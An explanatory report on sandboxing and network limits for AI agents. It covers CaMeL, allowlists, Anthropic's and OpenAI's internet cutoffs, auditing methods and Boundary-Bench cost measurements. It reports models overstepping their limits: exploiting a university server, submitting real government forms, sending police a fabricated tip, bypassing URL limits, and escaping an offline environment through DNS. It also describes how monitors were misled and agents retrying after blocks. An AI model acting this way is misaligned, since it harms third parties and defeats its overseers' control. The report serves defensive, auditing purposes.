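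An allowlist couldn't have made this distinction, since both addresses use the same permitted mail server. The network limit restricts which servers the system can contact, while CaMeL controls what data may go into a particular request. Developers should use both, because a program that opened its own connection outside CaMeL's interpreter would bypass the tags.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, with comparable performance on the tasks themselves. Davidovich and colleagues instead cite a loss of several percentage points in completed tasks. Both accounts support the security result, but it covers only the attacks in AgentDojo.

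The design also requires somebody to write the policies and decide who may read each document. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the use of Python because some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where data will go, and recommends a small language built for security. A fixed plan also works poorly when the next step depends on untrusted text. For example, an agent given a bug report can't know which files to open until it has read the report.

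### An allowlist for a bug-fixing agent

Suppose a company keeps the code for a Python weather app in a private GitHub repository. An agent has to read a bug report, fix the code, run the tests and propose the change to a programmer. The model runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the model's provider.

| Address | What the proxy permits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `github.com` | Downloading this repository and uploading to one branch | The agent needs the code and has to return its correction |
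| `api.github.com` | Reading this bug report and opening one pull request | The report describes the fault, and a programmer reviews the pull request |
| `pypi.org` | GET requests during setup only | This is the index of Python packages, which the installer uses to find the right versions |
| `files.pythonhosted.org` | GET requests during setup only | This site holds the package files |
| `docs.python.org` | GET requests | The agent may need to check how a Python function works |

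The GitHub entries need a proxy that can tell repositories apart, because a rule for the whole domain would let the agent post anywhere on the site that its credentials allowed. The proxy attaches those credentials, so they never enter the sandbox. The last entry shows that even a long list can have gaps, since neither Codex's 71 domains nor Claude Code's "Trusted" list includes Python's documentation.

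If the bug report contains the script from OpenAI's example, the agent may well run it, but the proxy will block the connection because the outside website isn't on the list. If an attacker rewrites the script to use GitHub instead, the attack will still fail because the proxy allows uploads only to the company's own repository.

The agent could still copy a password into its proposed change. That would matter less in a private repository, which the attacker can't read. In a public one, uploading the change would publish the password before a programmer reviewed it, so the sandbox should contain no passwords.

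Packages are the other remaining risk, because anyone can publish one on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. The setup phase therefore installs only the versions already chosen for the project and finishes before the agent reads the bug report. If the fix needs a new library, the agent must ask for it, and a programmer can allow access to the two package sites for one more installation.

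The list blocks at least one legitimate job. The app has a test that requests the Paris forecast from the live weather service and checks that the app displays it correctly. The weather service isn't on the list, so the test fails even if the agent has fixed the bug. The company could permit that one host while the test runs, allow only GET requests, and have the proxy attach the service's key. It could also give the agent a recording of an old forecast, which needs no network. But if the service has since changed its format, the recording would hide the bug the agent is trying to fix.

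## Training and testing models without the live internet

During 2026, OpenAI switched to training its frontier models, the most advanced ones it builds, on stored web pages and simulated websites instead of the live internet. Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models. These are probably the largest network limits that AI companies have adopted voluntarily.

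Agents learn to browse largely by practice. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way on real websites will make mistakes on them while it learns.

### Anthropic's cutoff of October 9

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on July 23, the day it began searching its records for breaches. By the end of August, it had built a classifier that checks an agent's actions during an evaluation. If the agent aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The company had also cut internet access, but only for hacking exercises and some other high-risk evaluations.

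Anthropic's search of the records then found problems in much more ordinary work. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, summarised the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October, several of which involved US government websites. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview received an error while using a university's public analysis tool. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and found a flaw in that code that let it run commands on the server. It then finished the calculation. Removing the interpreter from the model's own sandbox might not have prevented this, because the commands ran on the university's computer.

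Other models submitted forms they should not have. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

Claude Mythos 5 accessed public data that normally costs money. A local government's property map sent working access tokens, which serve as keys, to every visitor's browser, and the model used them to query the map's server directly. Some of Anthropic's fetch tools also limit the length of addresses they accept, to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. Several models used free URL shorteners to get around this limit.

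In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote in the tip form that the sender remembered someone who matched the description near a street listed on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank and sent the form.

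The model's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis may change its view. A proxy that refused POST requests would probably have stopped the tip, but might not have stopped the queries to the property map.

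Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September, and believes they had minimal real-world impact. The police account partly supports this. The tip went to spam and never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center, and the department found no sign of unauthorised access to its systems. But Anthropic did not find the submission until September 28. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable" and also objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a killing.

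Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, Anthropic thinks flawed training environments may have taught the models that finding loopholes earns a reward. It also admits that its alignment training is still insufficient for search and computer use.

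The cutoff will last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. In the company's tests, its new measures blocked every reported case. But it already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how the measures would handle a new trick.

In the meantime, Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. The public web search tests that developers commonly use run on the live internet by default, so a score from an offline version may not be comparable with a competitor's score from the live one.

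The cutoff would not have prevented every case in the report. In one, a company researcher was using Mythos 5 outside any evaluation when the model queried a state agency's database without paying. For such internal use, Anthropic relies on detecting and blocking bad actions, and it plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger isolation.

### OpenAI's path to an offline web

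Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a limited and more secure way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the workloads one at a time. But it went on to remove the live web from frontier training altogether.

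OpenAI added more restrictions in August, when it found that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, including limits on the model's network and tool access. It also halted RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI redesigned its network so that breaking into a single workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, which was sensible because the July agents got out through one.

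OpenAI was already training its models offline, using a stored web, when the next incident happened, although many news reports in October announced that it "will" do so. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement of October 23, in which the company says a model found a way out of its "offline world" on September 20.

ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, a report on the Israeli news site, gives the details. The agent had to identify a person from biographical facts and hints in something the person had posted. Its search tool produced no answer, so it tried other search engines, but the system blocked direct access to them. It kept looking and found a misconfigured part of the domain name system. A lookup in that system can carry a message, because the name in the request is text that may travel to an outside server, and the reply can contain text too.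 The agent used this route to put questions to an outside chatbot. To check the connection, it asked for the capital of France and got the answer "Paris".

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it about three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work as expected, and staff were confused about whether to end the run. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert. Under the procedure OpenAI had published in August, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false. If this alert was of that kind, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

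OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It added two blocks, says either one would have prevented the connection, and decided never to resume training the model involved. On September 28, during the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Training restarted on October 1.

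IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI now sets itself the standard that limits on what an agent can access must hold even when the agent makes sustained and sophisticated attempts to get around them. This is a much higher standard than blocking accidental connections. The September agent was looking for an answer to a search question, not trying to escape.

### Practising on stored pages

OpenAI's offline web consists of pages that the company has collected, indexed and stored. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that the models also use simulated internet environments. The models keep their browsers and other tools, but these connect only to material inside the closed system.

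Suppose a training task is to find out when a certain bridge opened. The agent types a search, and the request goes to OpenAI's index instead of a public search engine. The agent chooses a result and receives the saved copy of that page. If the page links to a longer history of the bridge, the agent can follow the link, provided the store also has the linked page. Software then scores the agent's answer.

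The agent can use stored pages to practise much of what it would need on the real web, such as wording a query, comparing sources and noticing that a page does not answer the question. Stored pages also make it easier to compare two versions of a model, because both can receive exactly the same pages, whereas a live site may change between tests.

The gaps are easiest to see in ChatGPT's offline web search, a customer product built on the same idea. OpenAI's help page says the model can open a particular address only if the page is in the index or cache. OpenAI recommends the feature for general research and advises against it for work that needs up-to-the-minute information or evidence fit for an audit.

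A saved page also has no working server behind it. The agent can read a shop's price list but can't log in, place an order or see changes it makes appear on the site. A simulated shop can support these actions with invented accounts and money. But it includes only the difficulties its developers thought of, while a real shop might send a login code to somebody's phone or redesign its checkout overnight.

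Simulations can also break, as the practice copy of the government form may have done. The model in that case had access to the live web and ended up submitting the real form. Without that access, the same failure would only have ruined the exercise.

An incomplete store could make agents more likely to look for forbidden routes, which both companies have seen them do when they get stuck. If the page with the answer is missing, the task is impossible. Developers can reduce this risk by checking that every question has an answer in the store, or by rewarding a model for reporting that it can't find the answer.

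A more speculative worry is that a model trained only on simulated websites might more readily mistake the real internet for a simulation. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation before it published its malicious package. Some final training or testing on live sites might help, but would require the access that OpenAI has removed.

### What stayed connected

The two limits cover different stages of a model's development, and both leave large parts of each company's business alone.

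| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Work without live access | All internal evaluations | Frontier training and, apparently, most evaluations |
| Replacement | Offline versions of some evaluations | Stored pages and simulated sites |
| What keeps a connection | Staff's everyday use of agents, and customers' products | Some supporting services, and customers' products |
| Condition for restoring access | Anthropic confirms that its safeguards reliably catch the behaviour | Safeguards improve enough to "justify broader internet access" |

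Each company decides whether it has met its own condition for restoring access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI did not explain what the necessary improvements would be. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether either company had restored access too early.

Neither policy stops models from running code they write. OpenAI's models can still write and run programs in coding environments during training. The company now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that executes model-written code, a kind of confinement that Mitchell and colleagues' introduction would permit.

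Customers' agents still use the live web. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as agents that run continuously, each with its own computer, and work across the apps their users connect. Codex users can still turn on network access, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. Anthropic's October report announced no change to web access in its customer products.

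One reason the companies treat customers differently is that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training, as OpenAI's October 23 post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, notes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and other controls as models gain access to the outside world.

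This is reasonable for a half-trained model, but it fits Anthropic's cases less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale when it sent the false tip, so finishing a model's training does not by itself make live access safe. The evaluation conditions may still have contributed, since a customer would rarely ask for example tasks on random web pages.

The ban on live internet access in training was still in force when *Managing frontier AI risk* appeared on November 18. The company was also still holding back the model GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledged that its new requirements slow down releases.

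### The cost of unplugging

Before OpenAI explained its policy, people who knew the work had argued that disconnecting models from the internet was much harder than it sounded. In September, an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote on X that nearly every one of his posts drew five to ten comments telling the company to just unplug its models. He replied that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments. This objection is serious because any of those changes could open a new route to the internet by mistake, and the misconfiguration of September 20 shows that an agent needs only a small opening.

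Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more practical objection in *Fortune*. He argued that a company that separated its data centres from the internet would in effect have to move its research teams into them, whether in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

OpenAI's arrangement avoids the move to Iowa because it takes the live web away from the agents without sealing off the whole data centre. ynet reports the company's explanation that it needs outside connections to run and supervise its experiments, so it cannot disconnect the infrastructure completely. Adler's objection therefore applies to a stricter measure than the one OpenAI chose. (The November post describes barriers that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet", which presumably allows for some controlled exceptions.)

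His point about acting alone is harder to answer. OpenAI was not entirely alone, since Anthropic had announced its own cutoff two weeks before OpenAI's post, but Anthropic's announcement was about evaluations, not training. A competitor that kept training on live sites might produce a better browsing agent. OpenAI accepts that a live connection is useful for teaching web skills, but argues that the danger to other people's systems currently outweighs the benefit, and that training and most evaluation can be done without one. A fair test would train the same model with and without live access and compare the results on real websites.

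The work has been expensive even without sealing the buildings. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of workloads had not yet moved to the new environments. It gave safety and alignment research priority in the move. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

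The remaining connections are the weak point. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication services, and that its own attack tests found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network rules.

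## Checking that the limits hold

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the hacking exercises behind Claude's breaches, knew that the test machines could reach the internet. An auditor deciding whether to accept a deployment therefore can't rely on the settings a company describes. The auditor needs evidence from probes before each run, attack tests, live blocking, a later review of the logs, and outside investigation, because each of these checks can miss things that another might catch.

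### Probes before each run

The easiest check is to attempt the forbidden actions from inside the sandbox before the agent starts. Davidovich and colleagues did this in every sandbox they used to test coding agents. They used direct probes to attempt each prohibited operation, and adversarial probes to attempt ways around the rules, such as a nested shell, a child process, an unusual port, or a numerical address in place of a domain name. They also used enablement probes to confirm that permitted operations still worked, because a sandbox in which nothing works would pass all the other tests. If a required probe failed, the software replaced the sandbox with a fresh one before starting the agent.

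In Anthropic's exercises, one request to a public website would probably have revealed the open connection if sent from the right computer. Anthropic says the misconfiguration affected machines that Claude accessed during the exercise, so a test from the model's starting point alone might have missed it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents with impossible tasks tend to look for other routes. A tighter limit can make a task impossible, so the developer should confirm again that the tasks are solvable whenever the rules change.

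Probes check whether the rules work as written, so a sandbox with bad rules can still pass. Davidovich and colleagues' strictest policy stops an agent from changing system files but lets it read them, so a sandbox with a password in a readable file would pass. They also based their list of permitted domains on Claude Code's "Trusted" list, and theirs is about as broad. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got out through a service they were supposed to use, and an enablement probe would have found that service working correctly. Probes that run only at the start also miss later changes.

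### Attack tests

In an attack test, people or agents try to break the limits. Anthropic advises testers to have the model they are evaluating look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. Testers should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. People should watch closely, and the test should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

Instructing the model to escape matters because models differ greatly in how often they try without being told to. Anthropic gave eight models simulated coding tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A series of runs in which Mythos 5.1 made no attempt to escape, though encouraging about the model, would be poor evidence that the sandbox works, because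 nothing would have tested it.

OpenAI used automated attack tests to find a new class of prompt injection against its browser agent, and updated the agent's security in response. It has also worked with outside testers at CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, to attack its agent products.

The auditor should check exactly what the testers attacked, because a test of one component can't reveal a gap between components. Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it to make clear that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

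Testers can also miss the conditions that cause problems. Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. It has since added one, and expects other gaps remain. It also warns that future models may recognise a test and behave better during it.

Passing a test is more convincing if a deliberately bad system fails it. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its eight production models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs. Without that result, an auditor couldn't tell whether the eight models had behaved well or the simulation couldn't provoke an attack.

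### Blocking during the run

A live monitor inspects each tool call before the runtime carries it out. Anthropic ran its monitors over the records of its first three breaches to find out how well the monitors would have worked. The table compares the live monitor from Claude Code's auto mode with an offline monitor that reads the record afterwards.

| Run | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Actions that the offline monitor flagged |
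|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, malicious package | 66% | About 1% |
| Opus 4.7, real company's website | 55% | About 50% |
| Internal research model, unrelated company | 7% | Enough to catch the breach, but only because the model had described the harm itself |

Auto mode probably did badly on the internal model because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which its instructions tell it to allow. An agent can also keep working after a refusal. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. After three refusals in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to continue, which is little help if the agent is working overnight with nobody there to answer.

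Anthropic's hacking filters did much better, flagging more than 40% of the turns in each record, and a single flagged turn ends the session. But Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking exercises because they would interrupt too much of the intended work. An auditor should therefore ask which monitors are switched on in the deployment under review and count only those as safeguards.

The auditor should also see the emergency stop work in a drill, because OpenAI's emergency stop failed in September. The drill needs only a harmless forbidden action, such as a request to a test site that isn't on the allowed list.

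### Reading the logs afterwards

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random tenth of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs with a breach, and a 10% chance of including the one with the malicious package.

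Anthropic found the three incidents in those six runs within about a day of starting that search. To save time, it had an AI agent search the records. According to Anthropic, this approach missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator, and found the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

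Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly gives the impression that the company needed this scan to find them.

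The main difficulty was knowing which records existed. An auditor can look for transcripts missing from the review by comparing the number reviewed with a separate count of runs, such as one from the billing system.

A reviewer with complete records can still be misled by part of them. The offline monitor flagged only 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's repeated descriptions of the internet as simulated in its working notes. When Anthropic removed the notes and left only the prompts, tool calls and results, the share rose to about 50%. But the internal research model's notes revealed its breach, so removing notes everywhere would have hidden it. It therefore makes sense to run the monitor both with and without the notes.

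### How long a breach goes unnoticed

Anthropic took 72 days, from July 18 to September 28, to discover that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company told the police on October 8, after finishing its technical checks, according to *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a report on the Japanese technology site ITmedia. The police therefore had an invented witness statement for 82 days before anyone explained where it came from, and only luck kept it from doing damage.

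Detection time is worth measuring separately because it determines how much anyone can still do to limit the harm. In a count of incidents, this case would look the same as one that the company had caught in a minute. Even a thorough review the next morning would have found Claude's malicious package only after the harm was done.

Slow detection also delays every later step. The Next Web points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it. Companies also can't count on victims to alert them, as Claude's breaches showed.

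An auditor should ask how long it took to discover the action, and how long after discovery it took to stop it and to tell the people affected. The auditor should also see the worst cases separately, because averages can hide them. In its September incident, OpenAI discovered the action quickly but was slow to stop it.

### Outside investigation

Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four breaches. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and the two can agree to extend it. As of early November 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation.

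The agreement was useful before METR reported anything, because preparing for it led Anthropic to discover the fourth breach. A company that has to hand over its records may find problems just by organizing those records.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, although it did neither. A review on those terms can find weak reasoning in the report but can't find a breach that the report leaves out.

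METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from the investigation of the breaches. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but says they protect commercial secrets and keep other developers from copying the methods.

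That may be a fair reason, but an auditor would still have to take much of the report on trust. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on the removed material. An auditor should treat that right as a minimum.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Six breaches in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If every run of a new system independently carries the same risk, the chance of no breaches in *n* runs is (1 − 1/23,500)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% at about 70,400 runs, so that many runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the risk, gives 70,500.

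The shortcut also works in reverse, so after *n* clean runs an auditor can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 3 in *n*. A thousand clean runs rule out only rates above roughly one in 333. A company whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day could be just under that limit and still have nearly 30 breaches a day. More clean runs lower the limit but never bring it to zero, and even 70,500 would be compatible with about 43 breaches in every million tasks.

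Real runs are also not independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs with incidents involved the same exercise and victim. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, which doubles the number of clean runs required to about 141,000.

Repeating a task many times adds less information than running as many different tasks. ITmedia reports that Anthropic runs each of its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times. A test of 100 tasks, each run 705 times, has 70,500 runs but only 100 task set-ups that could be faulty. The upper bound for faulty set-ups is therefore about 3% of tasks, not one in 23,500.

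A company can make its breach rate look very low by choosing a large denominator. The four breaches involved seven runs. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives a rate of one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts came from work in which this kind of breach was unlikely.

Auditors would use their time better by creating the dangerous conditions on purpose. Anthropic did this in its simulated version of the package exercise. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the best-behaved of the eight models, took a severely harmful action in 12% of runs. At that rate, 24 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such action. These rates don't predict ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models and some models correctly said the environment was a simulation. But they suggest that the overall rate in the first search was low in large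 part because such conditions rarely came up. Because the models differed so much, a company also needs to run new tests when it changes the model.

### Evidence to demand

An auditor should reject a deployment if the company can't supply the first item below, because if it hasn't tested the limits, it has no basis for claiming they work.

- Probe results for each run, from every machine the agent can reach, and a record of a failed probe that stopped a run.
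- An attack test of the same model, tools and settings as the deployment, with a list of the parts that nobody attacked and the result for a deliberately faulty system.
- A timed drill, from a forbidden tool call to the end of the run.
- The number of runs, the number reviewed, and a separate count that matches.
- The dates on which past incidents happened, came to light, ended and reached the people affected.
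- The upper bound from any clean test, with the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs.
- The outside investigator's terms, including who chose the records and who could remove findings.

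## What the limits cost in useful work

A sandbox can pass every check and still stop an agent from doing its job. Davidovich and colleagues built their restricted sandboxes to measure this effect. Their test, Boundary-Bench, gives coding agents the same tasks under increasingly strict rules and records how many they complete and how much the model costs to run.

### Twelve agents under three policies

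The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public set of 89 jobs that an agent does by typing commands, such as compiling a database program or setting up a web server. Of the twelve models tested, OpenAI's three ran in Codex, Anthropic's four in Claude Code, and xAI's Grok 4.5 in the company's Grok Build. The other four, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, ran in a general-purpose runtime called Terminus-2. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 runs.

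Under the loosest policy, the agent had administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and permission to write almost anywhere. The second policy removed the administrator rights but left the files and the network open. The strictest policy also limited the network to 205 domains, made the system's own folders read-only, and blocked the remaining ways to gain extra privileges.

Under the strictest policy, success rates fell for all twelve agents, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but by far the largest increase in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model in the test, had the smallest increase in cost, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

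Dividing cost by completed tasks puts the two losses on one scale. Luna's cost per success rose from about 21 cents to 32 cents, and Grok 4.5's rose from 63 cents to $1.85. Without restrictions, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost the same, and Sol succeeded slightly more often. Under the strictest policy, their success rates were again nearly equal, but Grok cost twice as much as Sol. A company choosing between them on an ordinary benchmark would not see this difference.

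For most companies, the additional failed tasks probably matter more than the price of the model. A failed task may take a programmer an hour, which costs far more than any of these amounts.

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Six required the agent to put files in a protected folder, for example by installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh needed a file from Hugging Face, which was not on the list of permitted domains. Agents still passed that task 13 times without getting the data, because the automatic check only tested whether they submitted the right number. They may have memorised the number in training.

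The other 82 tasks remained solvable. Terminal-Bench's own solutions still worked for 50 of them, and for the remaining 32 the researchers wrote new solutions that followed the rules.

### How much of the loss came from the network limit?

Most of the drop in success came before the researchers restricted the network. They also swapped the runtimes of Luna and Grok 4.5 to separate the model's effect from that of the software around it.

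| Model and runtime | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build | 34.5% | 27.3% | 25.5% |
| Grok 4.5 in Codex | 76.8% | 65.5% | 62.9% |
| Average of the twelve main pairs | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% |

On average, the twelve pairs lost 12.3 points without administrator rights and another 2.0 under the full policy. Luna in Codex lost 15.3 points and then another 2.7. Grok 4.5 lost 9.0 points and then regained 1.9. That gain may well be chance, because it amounts to five more successes in 267 runs and the same model's score fell under the full policy in Codex.

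The two-point drop can't be attributed to the network limit alone, because the last step changed the network, the folders and the privileges together. The order of the limits also matters, because a task that already fails for lack of administrator rights can't fail again when network access is restricted.

The tasks were also a weak test of how much a network limit hinders work. The reference solutions for 53 of the 89 need no connection. The other 36 mostly need software or data from a known source, and when that source was not on the list of permitted sites, a permitted site usually had a substitute. Only the Hugging Face task became impossible because of the network list alone. The same list would have been useless to an agent that had to compare prices in a dozen shops.

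Some of those substitutes depended on how broad the list was. For two tasks, the researchers' own solutions fetched data from `amazonaws.com`. The list permits that domain and all its subdomains, where an attacker can also rent space. A company that closed this gap would have a safer list but would probably lose more useful work than Boundary-Bench measured.

Part of the loss from removing administrator rights comes from the seven impossible tasks. Most of them already failed at the second step, because an ordinary user can't normally write to the system's folders either. On the 82 solvable tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% and then to 65.1%. These figures include the researchers' corrections to five automatic checks that could reject valid work. The full policy lowered success by 7.4 points on work that was still possible, about half the loss on the whole set.

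Costs followed a different pattern from success rates. One round of all 89 tasks by all twelve agents cost about $993 without restrictions, $1,123 without administrator rights and $1,325 under the full policy, so moving to the full policy added more than removing administrator rights had. Three models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5, accounted for almost nine-tenths of the second increase. The agents often still completed the tasks under the full policy, but it took them more work.

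The researchers did only three runs per task and give no confidence intervals for the differences between agents. All four researchers work for Accomplish AI, the company that paid for the tests. They measured how much the policy reduces useful work but did not test whether it would stop an attack.

### What agents do when a rule blocks them

The agents rarely gave up. On the solvable tasks, the share of runs that stopped early barely changed, rising from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

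To find out what the money was spent on, Davidovich and colleagues ran Luna on two tasks, 100 times each without restrictions and 100 times each under the full policy. Under the full policy, Luna compiled a program called CompCert in 84% of runs, nearly as often as without restrictions, but the median cost was 2.9 times as high. On the other task, which involved training an image classifier, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. Almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code because the agent could not install the finished version. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

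Success on one statistics task fell from 88.9% to zero when agents could reach only a list of permitted addresses, although nearly all of them calculated the right answer. The task required a package for the programming language R. Programmers usually download these packages from CRAN, a public collection that was not on the list, and requests to its main sites were refused in 31 of 36 runs. The agents tried alternatives until they found the package in a permitted Ubuntu collection. But each agent installed it where only its own script could find it, so the checks that opened a new R session failed every time.

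Under the full policy, a third of the runs with complete records hit at least one block. Runs that hit the network limit hit it 10.5 times on average, and one hit it 171 times. Some of these hits were automatic retries by an installer, but the agents also kept returning to sites that were already blocked.

The agents had no warning of these rules. A company could give its agent the list of permitted sites and folders, which might prevent many of the wasted attempts. It could also tell the agent to stop and ask after a refusal, but somebody would then have to be there to answer.

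A company can estimate its own losses with fairly little effort by rerunning its staff's solutions to past jobs under the new policy and noting which ones break. In Boundary-Bench, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose usual solution still worked. On the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the cost was 2.59 times as high. The broken solutions also show which site or folder the company could allow to recover the work.

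### The price of CaMeL and Progent

Boundary-Bench applies one set of rules to every task, while CaMeL fixes a plan before any model reads untrusted text and decides separately whether to allow each tool call. CaMeL's approach uses more tokens, the small pieces of text that companies usually count when charging for a model.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent without a defence. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that a task with CaMeL took an average of 165 seconds on a Gemini model and 105 on a Llama model. It reports a slowdown of tenfold to a hundredfold, but its other timings imply roughly tenfold. Both papers are by researchers who propose rival defences and so had a reason to look for CaMeL's weak points.

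Operating a screen is harder for CaMeL than calling tools, because its plan has to cover every window or message that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a cost of $5.40 for a set of 17 desktop tasks, or $11.57 with an added check against misleading screen content. These costs can't be fairly compared with the undefended agent's, because the researchers ran that agent on their own hardware and counted its cost as zero.

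CaMeL also needs better tool documentation than an ordinary agent. If a tool returns a list of invoices, an ordinary agent can work out the list's layout by reading it. CaMeL's planner has to write the program before it sees the list, so the developer must describe the layout beforehand. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a company with twenty tools of its own, but less so for one that uses hundreds of tools from other suppliers, who may change them without notice.

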